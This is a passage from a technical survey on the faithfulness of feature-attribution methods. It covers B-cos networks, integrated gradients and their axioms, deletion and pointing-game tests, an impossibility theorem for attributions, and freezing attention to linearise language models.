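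A defender of B-cos networks can answer that faithfulness concerns how a network computes its output, so networks that compute the same output differently should have different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg treated the opposite view as a working assumption that not everyone has to accept. The defender's argument is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't justify the figure of 1.28. In the three-unit network, x2 affects both the weighted sums and the cosine factors, and these effects cancel. The explanation includes only the effect on the sums, so it reflects only part of the computation.

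Even a single network may not have one natural division between the part held fixed and the part treated as linear. In a SwiGLU unit, the gate is z·s(z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs and s(z) lies between 0 and 1. The unit multiplies the gate by the value u, a second weighted sum of the same inputs, to give s(z)·z·u. One exact sum fixes the gate and treats u as the linear part, while another fixes s(z)·u and treats z as the linear part. The names "gate" and "value" suggest the first, but multiplication is symmetric, so the formula gives no reason to prefer it.

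### Matching the gradient

The gradient avoids this problem because networks that compute the same function have the same gradient. For both B-cos networks that output x1, the gradient is (1, 0). In ReLU networks without biases, the weights given by the architecture equal the gradient, so there is no need to choose between them.

Hesse and colleagues connected gradient contributions to *integrated gradients*, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. The method averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the total change in that feature. If f(ax) = a^k·f(x) with k ≥ 1, and the baseline is all zeros, each result equals the ordinary gradient contribution divided by k. This gives 2.952 and −1.152 for the B-cos unit, and 3 and 3 for the pay example.

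The gradient gives exact weights only if the function's output scales in proportion to its input, and many networks' outputs do not. If a network starts with layer normalisation, which divides the input by its own spread, x and 2x produce the same output, and the gradient contributions add up to zero whatever that output is. For the product x1·x2, the gradient contributions add up to twice the output. The stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola pulls the dynamic weights towards the gradient, but exact weights for this function cannot reach it.

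Using the gradient also assumes that an explanation should describe small changes around x and, through the gradient's link to integrated gradients, compare x with an input of zeros. This comparison is natural for images, where zeros usually encode black, but less natural for a patient's record, where a blood pressure of zero is not a neutral value.

### Requiring alignment

Groß and colleagues base the meaning of their exact sums on alignment (Section 2). However, alignment with the input cannot by itself select an exact sum. Since W(x)x always equals f(x), the cosine between the weights and the input is

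cosine = f(x) / (‖W(x)‖·‖x‖)

For a positive output, shorter weight vectors are therefore better aligned with the input. The shortest exact weight vector is always f(x)·x/‖x‖², whose cosine with the input is 1. For the B-cos unit at (3, 4), the cosine is 0.35 for the gradient and 0.6 for the dynamic weights. Choosing the best-aligned weights would show the user a rescaled copy of the input.

Alignment is informative only when it concerns weight vectors that the network learned in training and that could have failed to match the input. Böhle and colleagues use it this way when they read the dynamic weights as a reflection of the learned weights that best match a given image. But the architecture still has to determine which vectors count as weights and how to combine them. The alignment argument therefore relies on the assumption behind the architecture's division, and also assumes that training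 aligned the weights. It gives a good reason to reject f(x)·x/‖x‖², which contains no learned pattern, but a weaker reason to reject the gradient, which does.

### What axioms can settle

Sundararajan and colleagues hoped to replace such judgements with axioms, general requirements that any good attribution method should meet. They started with *path methods*, which move from a baseline to the input along some path and credit each feature with the change in output that its movement causes.

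In the pay example, the path runs from (0, 0) to (2, 3). If the hours rise first, pay stays at zero until the wage rises, so the wage receives credit for all 6 euros. If the wage rises first, the hours receive all the credit. Along the straight line, each receives credit for 3 euros. These are the three sums from the beginning of this section. The credits add up to exactly 6 euros along any path.

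Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe how much freedom four common axioms leave:

- The contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output.
- The contributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate contributions.
- A feature that never affects the output receives zero.
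- No contribution is negative if moving any feature from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output.

For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy all four axioms are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths change each input in only one direction. Every division of the 6 euros into two non-negative parts comes from such an average, so in this example the axioms exclude only negative contributions.

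Two further axioms are enough to single out integrated gradients among methods that use one path without turning back. The first requires that features with interchangeable roles and equal values receive equal credit. The second requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not affect the result. Earlier proofs of uniqueness had gaps, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) refuted one of them with a path that turns back but still satisfies the proof's axioms.

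The remaining disagreements are about what counts as fair. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2), the Shapley value gives each feature half the output, while integrated gradients gives x1 100/101 of it because x1 enters the product 100 times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal split naive. For the smaller of x1 and x2 at (1, 3), integrated gradients credits only x1, while the Shapley value again gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these two answers "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that there is unlikely to be a single best method, and suggest choosing axioms to suit the application.

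The choice may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that methods satisfying the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues tend to produce similar attributions. This argument applies to path methods but not to B-cos contributions, which can violate the axiom about features that never affect the output, as they do in the three-unit network.

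### Identifiability in LocalGLMnet

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if only one setting of its parameters fits a given relationship. Richman and Wüthrich (2021) warn in *LocalGLMnet* that "we do not have full identifiability" for a regression model of the same form as the mesomorphic networks in Section 2, with a term βj(x)·xj for each feature. For example, the coefficient βj(x) could be xk/xj, which would make the term for feature j equal to a different feature, xk.

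They report that this never happened in their tests, and think that the form of the model largely guides the training towards sensible coefficients. One test used 100,000 artificial examples with eight features and this true relationship:

½x1 − ¼x2² + ½|x3|·sin(2x3) + ½x4x5 + ⅛x5²x6

The true formula does not use the features x7 and x8. On new data the model's mean squared error was 1.0047, compared with 0.9955 for the true formula and 1.5274 for linear regression. The coefficient of x1 stayed close to ½, and those of x7 and x8 stayed close to zero.

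To find interactions, Richman and Wüthrich calculate how fast each coefficient changes with every feature and fit smooth curves to the results. If βj(x) changes only with xj, feature j has a curved effect but doesn't interact with the others. If it also changes with xk, features j and k interact. In the test, the coefficient of x4 changed with x5 and the coefficient of x5 changed with x4, which suggests that the model had split the product x4x5 between the two coefficients. The interaction between x5 and x6 appeared only in the coefficient of x5. Richman and Wüthrich explain that the data don't determine where this term belongs, so the model can assign it to either feature or split it between them.

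An analyst would therefore miss the interaction by examining only x6's coefficient, but would find it by checking all the coefficients. This check works because it involves examining how the weights are computed, and it needs many inputs rather than one.

Richman and Wüthrich also anticipate the lender's problem, in which a feature has a coefficient of zero but controls the coefficient of another feature. They measure how much the coefficient of a random feature fluctuates, and consider dropping real features whose coefficients fluctuate no more than that. They then retrain the model without those features. If the error rises noticeably, the features were influencing other coefficients. On French motor insurance data, with 610,206 records for training, they removed the area code and the vehicle's power. The error on new data fell slightly, from 23.945 to 23.912, so neither feature seems to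 have had an important influence on the other coefficients.

Some evidence suggests that different training methods arrive at similar coefficients. *A tree-based varying coefficient model* (2024) builds the coefficients from decision trees instead of a neural network, and reports a similar structure and comparable accuracy. The coefficients are therefore less likely to be an accident of training. But both methods start from the same weighted sum, so their agreement can't show that this sum is the right way to divide up the prediction.

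Splittgerber and colleagues address this ambiguity in LiD-GLM, where the neural correction could absorb or cancel the fixed linear effects. They make this harder by limiting how fast the correction can change and by starting training from an ordinary fitted regression. For full identifiability, they add a step after training. They find the part of the correction that a linear function of the features can reproduce on the training data, and move it into the linear coefficients. Each coefficient then has a single value, although that value depends on which examples are in the training data.

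## Whether contributions predict what happens when the input changes

When several exact sums fit the same output, one way to choose between them is by how well each helps people predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer make such predictions.

They also turn the definition into a measurement. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer then predicts again with access to the model's explanation of its first answer. The score is

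(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 0.25, because the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. Mayne and colleagues scored explanations that 18 language models wrote of their own answers. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them about people such as patients or employees, and paired people whose records differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observers' errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to a wrong prediction.

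The same measurement would work for a list of contributions. In the lender's first model from Section 4, an applicant with a complete form and no missed payments gets contributions of 2 and 0. An observer who relies on these contributions would wrongly predict that the applicant could miss a payment and still get the loan. Someone who had never seen the explanation might well have guessed correctly.

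### Why defenders of exact sums may reject this standard

A defender of exact sums can argue that contributions break down one output, and that what the network would do with another input is a separate question. Similarly, a shop receipt whose prices add up to the total is correct even if the shop gives a discount on larger purchases, which makes the receipt a poor guide to the cost of a fuller basket. The definition of faithfulness that Groß and colleagues use (Section 2) also concerns only the input at hand.

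This position is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people want from explanations. An applicant who asks what to change, or a doctor who asks whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray, wants to know how the model would respond to a different input.

Researchers who build these networks don't fully hold to the position either. Böhle and colleagues use a localisation test to evaluate how faithful their explanations are, and Wang and colleagues present their deletion scores as measures of faithfulness. Even Groß and colleagues list testing faithfulness on realistic inputs as a next step.

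### Deleting words from a text

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and runs the network again. The network computes new dynamic weights for the shortened input, so the result includes the removed features' effect on the weights. The original test of self-explaining networks left this effect out because it kept the other coefficients fixed (Section 3).

Wang and colleagues used two measures. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted class's probability after masking the highest-ranked words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those words. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. The researchers masked or kept 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the words and averaged the results.

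They compared the contributions from a B-cos version of BERT with explanations from six other methods. The table gives comprehensiveness scores for the most informative comparisons. DecompX passes each word's share separately through the layers of a transformer, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random subsets of words.

| Network | Explanation | News topics | Film reviews | Hate speech |
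|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional BERT | Input × Gradient | 15.3 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
| Conventional BERT | DecompX | 52.2 | 57.9 | 44.9 |
| Conventional BERT | Shapley sampling | 44.0 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT | Input × Gradient | 26.9 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT | Shapley sampling | 15.9 | 36.0 | 39.6 |
| B-cos BERT | LIME | 58.0 | 70.1 | 40.8 |
| B-cos BERT | its own contributions | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

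The B-cos contributions beat the best method on conventional BERT by an average of 14.6 points. Part of this lead may come from the network rather than the explanation. Any reasonable ranking will score higher on a model whose confidence drops easily when words are removed, and on film reviews the score of Input × Gradient rises from 18.3 on conventional BERT to 61.7 on the B-cos network. Comparisons within the B-cos network are fairer, and there the contributions lead the next best method by 6.2, 5.3 and 14.7 points, which is smaller on average but still clear.

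The table also helps in choosing between the exact sums in Section 5. For a single B-cos unit at (3, 4), the gradient came closer than the dynamic weights to the effect of removing the second feature. But in the full network, the dynamic weights predict the effect of removing words better than the gradient does on all three tasks. This is probably because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and deleting a word is a large change.

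The B-cos contributions had negative sufficiency scores (−1.3, −3.0 and −4.9), which means the network was more confident with only the selected words than with the full text. This is expected if the ranking puts words that count against the class at the bottom, where the test removes them.

The standard objection to deletion tests is that masked texts are unlike the texts on which the classifier was trained. If the training data included no film reviews with 90% of their words missing, the classifier's confidence may drop only because the input is unusual. Wang and colleagues mention possible distortions from masking and acknowledge that their automatic measures may not fully capture faithfulness.

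Both scores also depend only on the order of the contributions, so any list that ranks the words the same way gets the same scores, whether or not its numbers add up to the output. The B-cos network's good results therefore support its ranking of words, but can't show that a word with a contribution of 4 matters twice as much as a word with a contribution of 2.

### Making deletions familiar to the network

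Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, whose work on networks without biases appeared in Section 1, later developed two tests that address the problem of strange inputs. The first, from 2023, uses the synthetic FunnyBirds dataset. Software draws cartoon-like birds from separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and can redraw the same bird without one part, filling the gap with background. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so this kind of picture isn't new to the network. The test then compares each part's contribution with the change in the output when that part is removed.

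The bird images are much simpler than photographs. Each class depends on a few parts that the researchers chose, so a method that works well on these images may fail when the evidence is spread over fur, texture and background.

Their second test, in-domain single deletion, dates from 2024 and uses ordinary photographs. The researchers first train the classifier further on images with missing patches, so that the test images resemble its training data. They then delete one patch at a time and check whether the patches with the largest contributions also cause the largest drops in the output. The test also allows fair comparisons between different networks, unlike one that deletes more and more of the image. In their results, models designed to be explainable did better than standard models.

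In-domain single deletion comes closest to the predictive standard for images of the tests in this section. But it tests the network after the extra training, and that network may behave differently from the one people use. Deleting a single patch also fails to reveal redundancy. If either of a dog's two ears is enough to identify it, deleting one ear changes little, so a method that gives both ears credit gets a low score.

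### Finding the right picture in a grid

The most common test of B-cos image classifiers is the *grid pointing game*, which involves no deletion. Researchers combine nine photographs of different classes into a three-by-three grid and generate an explanation for each class. The score is the share of the positive contributions that falls on the correct photograph. Evenly spread contributions would score 11%.

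Böhle and colleagues built 500 such grids from photographs that the network had classified correctly and with the most confidence. They compared the contributions with integrated gradients, both on the same B-cos network and on its conventional counterpart:

| Architecture | B-cos contributions | Integrated gradients, B-cos network | Integrated gradients, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 85.6% | 59.2% | 21.1% |
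| ResNet-50 | 90.2% | 57.5% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 93.4% | 46.3% | 24.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, longer training | 69.6% | 31.9% | 23.1% |
| Vision transformer, base size | 74.6% | 55.2% | 42.1% |
| Same, with four convolutional layers in front | 86.5% | 57.9% | 42.0% |

The tests of the two transformers used grids of four photographs, where spreading the contributions evenly would score 25%. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, also did well and is a stronger competitor than integrated gradients, but Böhle and colleagues point out that it explains only a fraction of the model.

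The test assumes that the network processes each photograph in the grid as it would process the photograph alone. This is roughly true for convolutional networks, because each unit takes its input from a small area of the image. The assumption is much less safe for transformers, because attention connects every part of the image to every other part. Böhle and colleagues therefore ran the transformers on overlapping windows of the grid, each the size of a normal image, so the scores in the last two rows come from a procedure that nobody uses in practice.

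Even for a convolutional network, an accurate explanation can score badly. If the green background of a neighbouring photograph raises the network's output for "frog", a faithful map should show this, but the test counts it as an error. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the largest contributions are nearly always in the right place.

Two experiments help separate the effects of exactness and alignment. Arya and colleagues applied the game to several versions of ResNet-18. The conventional network's contributions scored 21.4%. Those of a version converted to B-cos scored 47.2% with biases and 87.6% without them, although the two converted networks were almost equally accurate. The sum of the contributions omits the part of the output that comes from the biases, so exactness seems to matter. In the CIFAR-10 experiment from Section 2, the sum was exact throughout and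 localisation improved significantly as B rose, so high scores seem to need alignment as well as exactness.

Wang and colleagues adapted the test to text by joining passages from different classes. The share of the total positive B-cos contribution that fell on the right passage was 87.9% for news topics, 70.3% for film reviews and 77.6% for hate speech. An even spread would give 50%. B-cos had the best results on news and hate speech, but Shapley sampling applied to conventional BERT did slightly better on film reviews, with 71.3%.

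A high score shows that the contributions depend on the class being explained and locate its object. None of these scores involves predicting the effect of a change to the input, because the network runs only once on each grid and nobody removes the frog to see how the output for "frog" changes.

### Agreement with a known answer

In some tasks, researchers know which part of the input determines the correct label because they built the data that way. Groß and colleagues used three such tasks. The first attaches one of two small patterns, a house or a ring, to a random graph. The second uses the molecules with two halogen atoms described in Section 2. The third turns handwritten digits into graphs in which each node is a patch of similar pixels.

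If the known answer consists of k nodes, they take the k nodes with the largest contributions and divide the number of nodes in both sets by the number in either. If the answer has eight atoms and the explanation finds seven of them plus one wrong atom, the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78. They compared the B-cos contributions with integrated gradients, with GNNExplainer, which searches for the important links of a trained network, and with GSAT, a design that learns to select parts of the graph during training:

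| Task | B-cos contributions | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House or ring | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Halogen molecules | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Digits as graphs | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Groß and colleagues treat these scores as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness (Section 2). The two can differ when a network reaches the right label in a way its designers did not intend. A faithful explanation would then score low, and an explanation that hid what the network did could score high.

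In the digit task, the known answer is the set of patches that aren't completely black, so ranking patches by brightness would give a perfect overlap of 1 without any information about the network. This would be harder in the other two tasks, where the relevant nodes are less easy to identify.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow a similar comparison, because radiologists have drawn boxes around the diseased areas in some collections. Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks*, trained B-cos versions of ResNet-50 on two of these collections. One has 26,684 images labelled as pneumonia or no pneumonia, and the other has 15,000 images with labels for 14 conditions. They measured the share of positive contributions that fell inside the boxes. For comparison, they applied LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to a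 conventional ResNet-50.

On the pneumonia images, the standard B-cos network scored 11.2%, less than half LayerCAM's 23.8%. The boxes cover 11.65% of the image area, so contributions spread evenly over the image would have scored about the same. The network classified 82.7% of the images correctly, close to the conventional network's 82.9%, so poor classification does not explain the low score.

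The contribution maps had a visible grid pattern. Kleinmann and colleagues traced it to *strided convolutions*, which shrink the signal by computing it only at some positions, such as every second one. This can turn fine detail into false patterns, an effect called aliasing. They replaced these convolutions with versions that compute every position and smooth the result before shrinking it, using a frequency filter in one variant and blurring in the other.

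| Network and explanation | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, with altered and rebalanced training images | 14 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, LayerCAM | 23.8% | 26.2% | 22.0% |
| Standard B-cos | 11.2% | 15.4% | 28.0% |
| B-cos with frequency filter | 28.3% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| B-cos with blurring | 21.5% | 25.8% | – |

Smoothing helped in both pneumonia set-ups, but LayerCAM still did slightly better when the researchers altered and rebalanced the training images. On the 14 conditions, the standard B-cos network beat LayerCAM without smoothing, despite the grid pattern. Kleinmann and colleagues suggest this is because the images are cropped more tightly around the lungs.

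Kleinmann and colleagues describe the grid as an artefact that can mislead doctors. But it appeared in contributions that came directly from the network's arithmetic, so the network probably did weight the pixels unevenly. If so, the first map accurately showed an awkward computation, and smoothing changed that computation. Böhle and colleagues also retrained their model to get clearer explanations when they dealt with image edges (Section 2).

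The study gives a reason not to treat test scores as measures of faithfulness. One map scored 11.2% and another 28.3%, although both were exact sums. If an exact sum is faithful by construction, the two maps were equally faithful and the scores measure something else. The scores can measure faithfulness only if an exact sum can be unfaithful.

### An impossibility theorem

Good scores on particular datasets don't establish that contributions are reliable in general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that contributions from a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, do not in general reliably predict how the output responds when one feature changes.

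Suppose two models each have one feature. The output of model A rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature rises from 0 to 1, and keeps rising afterwards. The output of model B climbs from 0 to 1.5 as the feature rises from 0 to 0.75, then falls, passing 1 when the feature is 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the feature a contribution of 1 in both models when the feature is 1. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers the output of model B.

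The theorem has two conditions on the method:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's contribution is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

It also requires a rich class of models. For any behaviour near the input that the user wants to detect, and any two-piece linear function, the class must contain a model that behaves this way near the input and follows the function further away. Large ReLU networks meet this requirement. Finally, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

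Under these conditions, suppose someone uses the contributions to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let p be the lowest chance of a correct answer among rising models, and q the lowest among falling models. The theorem limits p + q to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. The proof constructs a rising model and a falling model with the same contribution, as in the example above.

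This result concerns worst cases, and explanations of real networks might do better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output tended to rise or fall, and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost every case, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as guessing.

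Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the plain gradient, which in a ReLU network equals the dynamic weights, so the experiment directly tests whether ordinary dynamic weights predict what the network does when the input changes. On some of the tables, the gradient did much better than guessing. On the images, where the researchers changed single pixels, it did no better than the other methods. They suspect that networks trained on simple tables are quite simple, so the local slope still predicts the output well some distance away.

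### Whether the theorem covers dynamic weights

The theorem does not apply to B-cos contributions because they violate linearity. The three-unit network in Section 5 outputs x1 for every input, so a linear and complete method must give x2 a contribution of zero, but the B-cos contribution of x2 is 1.28. The theorem also assumes that a method's result depends only on the function, the baseline and the input, whereas B-cos contributions depend on which units compute the function.

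The theorem does not apply to ReLU networks without biases, for another reason. With a baseline of zero, their contributions are complete and linear, but the networks are not rich enough. Doubling the input must double the output, so with a single positive feature such a network can only multiply it by a constant and cannot produce the rise and fall of model B. In these networks, dividing a contribution by its feature gives the gradient, if the feature isn't zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

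The lender's ReLU network shows why that last proviso matters. For an applicant with a missed payment, the weight of x2 is zero, and slight changes in x2 have no effect. But changing x2 from 1 to 0 raises the output by 3 and turns a refusal into a loan. In the data, x2 is always 0 or 1, so the contributions correctly predict the effect of slight changes that never occur, but not the effect of the change that does.

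The argument above doesn't strictly cover designs in which a second network computes the weights, because the function alone doesn't determine those weights, but its conclusion still holds. For example, three versions of the lender's model could have dynamic weights of (2 − 3·x2, 0), (−1, 0) and (−4 + 3·x2, 0). For an applicant with a complete form and a missed payment, all three give contributions of −1 and 0, so nobody can tell from the contributions which model is in use. Yet a missed payment lowers the output in the first model, has no effect in the second, and raises the output in the third.

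The stability penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola counters this by pulling the weights towards the gradient. It would penalise the first and third models but not the second. In theory, the designs in this report that limit how fast the weights change should therefore predict nearby behaviour best, although the B-cos networks have better test scores.

A second negative result does not require a rich model class, which addresses the possible objection that the theorem relies on contrived models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, reports that contributions of single features fail even for extremely simple functions that involve one group of correlated features. It also proves that scores for whole groups can succeed where scores for single features fail. The comparison of two features in Section 4 is similar, because the answer depends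 on whether the features agree, and neither determines it alone.

When it matters how a model responds to changed inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a model's output. At that number, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect more than 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the output doesn't change too fast as the input changes, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

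### Better predictions or more readable weights

The evidence for more readable weights is strong. B-cos contributions point to the right photograph, passage or group of atoms far more often than most competing methods do. Wang and colleagues also asked five students to rate explanations of 50 texts on a five-point scale. The students found the B-cos explanations easier to understand than those of three strong methods applied to conventional BERT, and agreed with them more. Both differences were statistically significant, but such agreement again shows only that the explanations are plausible.

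Evidence for better prediction comes mainly from deletion tests. The lead of 5 to 15 points within the same B-cos language model is hard to explain by plausibility alone, since the test measures how the model's output changes. In-domain single deletion supports the same conclusion for images. In both cases, the contributions helped predict which words or patches would affect the output most when deleted.

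A sparser explanation can be a worse guide to what the model would do without a given word. When Wang and colleagues raised B in their hate-speech model, the explanations became steadily sparser, with a few words receiving nearly all the credit, but comprehensiveness peaked at about B = 1.5 and then fell. They explain that at high values of B, most words have contributions close to zero, which makes their order unreliable.

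Deletion is also only one kind of change. A patient's age can rise by ten years, or a reviewer can replace "good" with "fine", without any feature being removed. The tests of B-cos networks described here don't cover such changes. They also don't measure how many predictions improve when observers see the contributions, as Mayne and colleagues did for written explanations. Until someone runs that experiment, high scores justify using B-cos contributions to find the parts of an input that the network depends on most, but not to forecast how the output will respond when those parts take new values.

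## Treating attention as fixed when explaining language models

Deleting a word from a text removes that word's information, but it also changes how a language model weighs the remaining words. The cause is attention (Section 1). The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a *value*, which is the information the token can pass on, and a *key*. The position that collects the information has a *query*, and multiplying the query by a token's key gives that token's score, z. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive proportions that add up to 1, and these are the weights on the values:

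ai = exp(zi) / (exp(z1) + exp(z2) + … + exp(zn))

output = a1·v1 + a2·v2 + … + an·vn

This example uses single numbers for the values, keys and queries, which are long vectors in real models. Suppose token A has the value 4 and a score of 3.2, and token B has the value 0 and a score of 1. The softmax gives them 0.9 and 0.1 of the attention, so the output is 0.9·4 + 0.1·0 = 3.6. The usual way to read contributions from this sum is *freezing*, or treating the attention proportions as constants. A then contributes 3.6 and B contributes 0.

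Now suppose B's key changes so that its score is also 3.2, while its value stays at 0. Each token gets half the attention, so the output falls to 2, with A contributing 2 and B still contributing 0. Only B has changed, but the whole drop of 1.6 appears in the explanation as a smaller contribution from A.

Without B, all the attention would go to A and the output would be 4. B therefore lowers the output by 0.4 in the first case and by 2 in the second, but its contribution is zero both times. The cosine factor in a B-cos unit caused the same kind of omission (Section 2), and B-cos language models also use the attention proportions as dynamic weights.

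In an older dispute about the proportions themselves, Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention as a faithful explanation in 2019, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied by clarifying when it can be informative (recounted in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, by You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In the example, attention alone would give B 10% and then 50% of the credit, although B passes on nothing. Methods that freeze attention avoid this error because they include the values, but they still leave out how the model computed the proportions.

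### Freezing a whole language model

Golden extended freezing from attention to every non-linear step of a language model by treating the divisors in the normalisation layers and the gates in layers such as SwiGLU (Section 4) as constants, along with the softmax proportions.

For example, a common type of normalisation divides the signal (3, 4) by 3.54, the square root of the average of its squared entries, and gives (0.85, 1.13). Freezing the divisor at 3.54 leaves this result unchanged. But if the signal doubles to (6, 8), the real layer still outputs (0.85, 1.13), while the frozen one outputs double that.

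Once these factors are constants, the layers collapse into fixed matrices (Section 1), provided that they have no biases, which is true of many openly available models. Standard software can then compute the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's rates of change with respect to the input. Golden calls the result the *detached Jacobian*, after the software command that does the freezing. It consists of one matrix per token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token enters as a vector of 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Multiplying every token's vector by its matrix and adding up the results gives the output vector from which the model predicts the next token:

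y = J0(x)·x0 + J1(x)·x1 + … + Jk(x)·xk

Golden checked this on the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", using models as large as a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary Jacobian, without freezing, did not come close to reproducing the output. The detached Jacobian reproduced it with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. The later, published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), used 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B, and the error fell below 10⁻¹³. Because the error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, it is almost certainly rounding error, so the sum is exact for practical purposes.

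Both versions state that the matrices reproduce the output only at the input for which the software computed them. The later version replaces the term "locally linear" with "pointwise linear" and adds that a short distance away the matrices would be "extremely different". Pointwise linearity is a much weaker property than the linearity of a ReLU network, whose dynamic weights stay the same throughout a region. Golden replies that a language model only receives vectors that stand for tokens, so there is no obvious need to explore the space between them. This is a fair answer to anyone who asks for stability under tiny changes, but replacing "bridge" with "road" gives another valid input, and the matrices for the first text don't predict the output for the second.

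The first token's matrix is especially informative about where the prediction comes from. In Llama models, the first token marks the start of the text, and its vector is the same for every text. Anything in its contribution that is specific to bridges or to Marin must therefore come from the matrix. This resembles the experiment in Section 4, where a network classified images with a constant in place of every pixel. The contribution is probably not minor, since Golden finds that the first token's matrix has the largest values.

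Golden also broke each matrix down into pairs of an input direction and an output direction, each pair with its own strength. In many of the matrices, a few pairs have nearly all the strength. The stable rank measures this concentration and equals 1 if only one pair has any strength. For the first token's matrix, it averaged 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B over 100 short phrases. For the text about the bridge, the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". A matrix with a stable rank this close to 1 turns most vectors into multiples of nearly the same output, so it already contains much of the prediction before it multiplies any vector.

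A steering experiment fits this reading. Golden took the matrix that an intermediate layer used for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of unrelated texts, and mixed the result into the model's own signal. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden regards this as a sign that the matrices capture meaning. The result also suggests that computing the matrix largely determined the output "Bridge", as the third position in this dispute would predict. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models.

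### Why researchers began to freeze attention

Treating attention as fixed predates Golden's work. Ali, Schnake and colleagues introduced it in *XAI for Transformers* (2022) to repair *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), a method that passes credit from the output back through the network one layer at a time. Each layer is supposed to divide all the credit it receives among its inputs, so that the final contributions add up to the output.

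Ali and colleagues showed that if credit in a transformer follows the gradient, the credits need not add up to the output. In the two-token example, multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 3.6 for A's value, 1.15 for A's key, −0.36 for B's key and 0.79 for the query. These add up to 5.18, but the output is 3.6. Under simplifying assumptions, Ali and colleagues proved that the excess is twice the covariance between scores and values, which measures how much high scores tend to go with high values. Here the covariance is 0.79, so the excess is 1.58.

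Normalisation has the opposite effect and makes nearly all the credit disappear (Section 5). The share that survives is

1 − variance / (variance + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, one millionth of the credit is left.

Treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants solves both problems. The contributions then add up to the output, apart from the part that comes from the biases, and the method requires only a small change to the code for Input × Gradient. However, it assigns no contribution to the queries or keys.

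Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They replaced every word of a text with a placeholder, restored the words in order of their contributions, and recorded the average probability of the right class. Higher scores are better:

| What is frozen | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotion in tweets | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.772 |
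| Attention | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.797 |
| Normalisation | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.838 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing normalisation. Freezing attention as well adds little on this test. It helped more on another test, in which the researchers removed the words with the smallest contributions first and measured how much the output changed. On that test, it reduced the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56.

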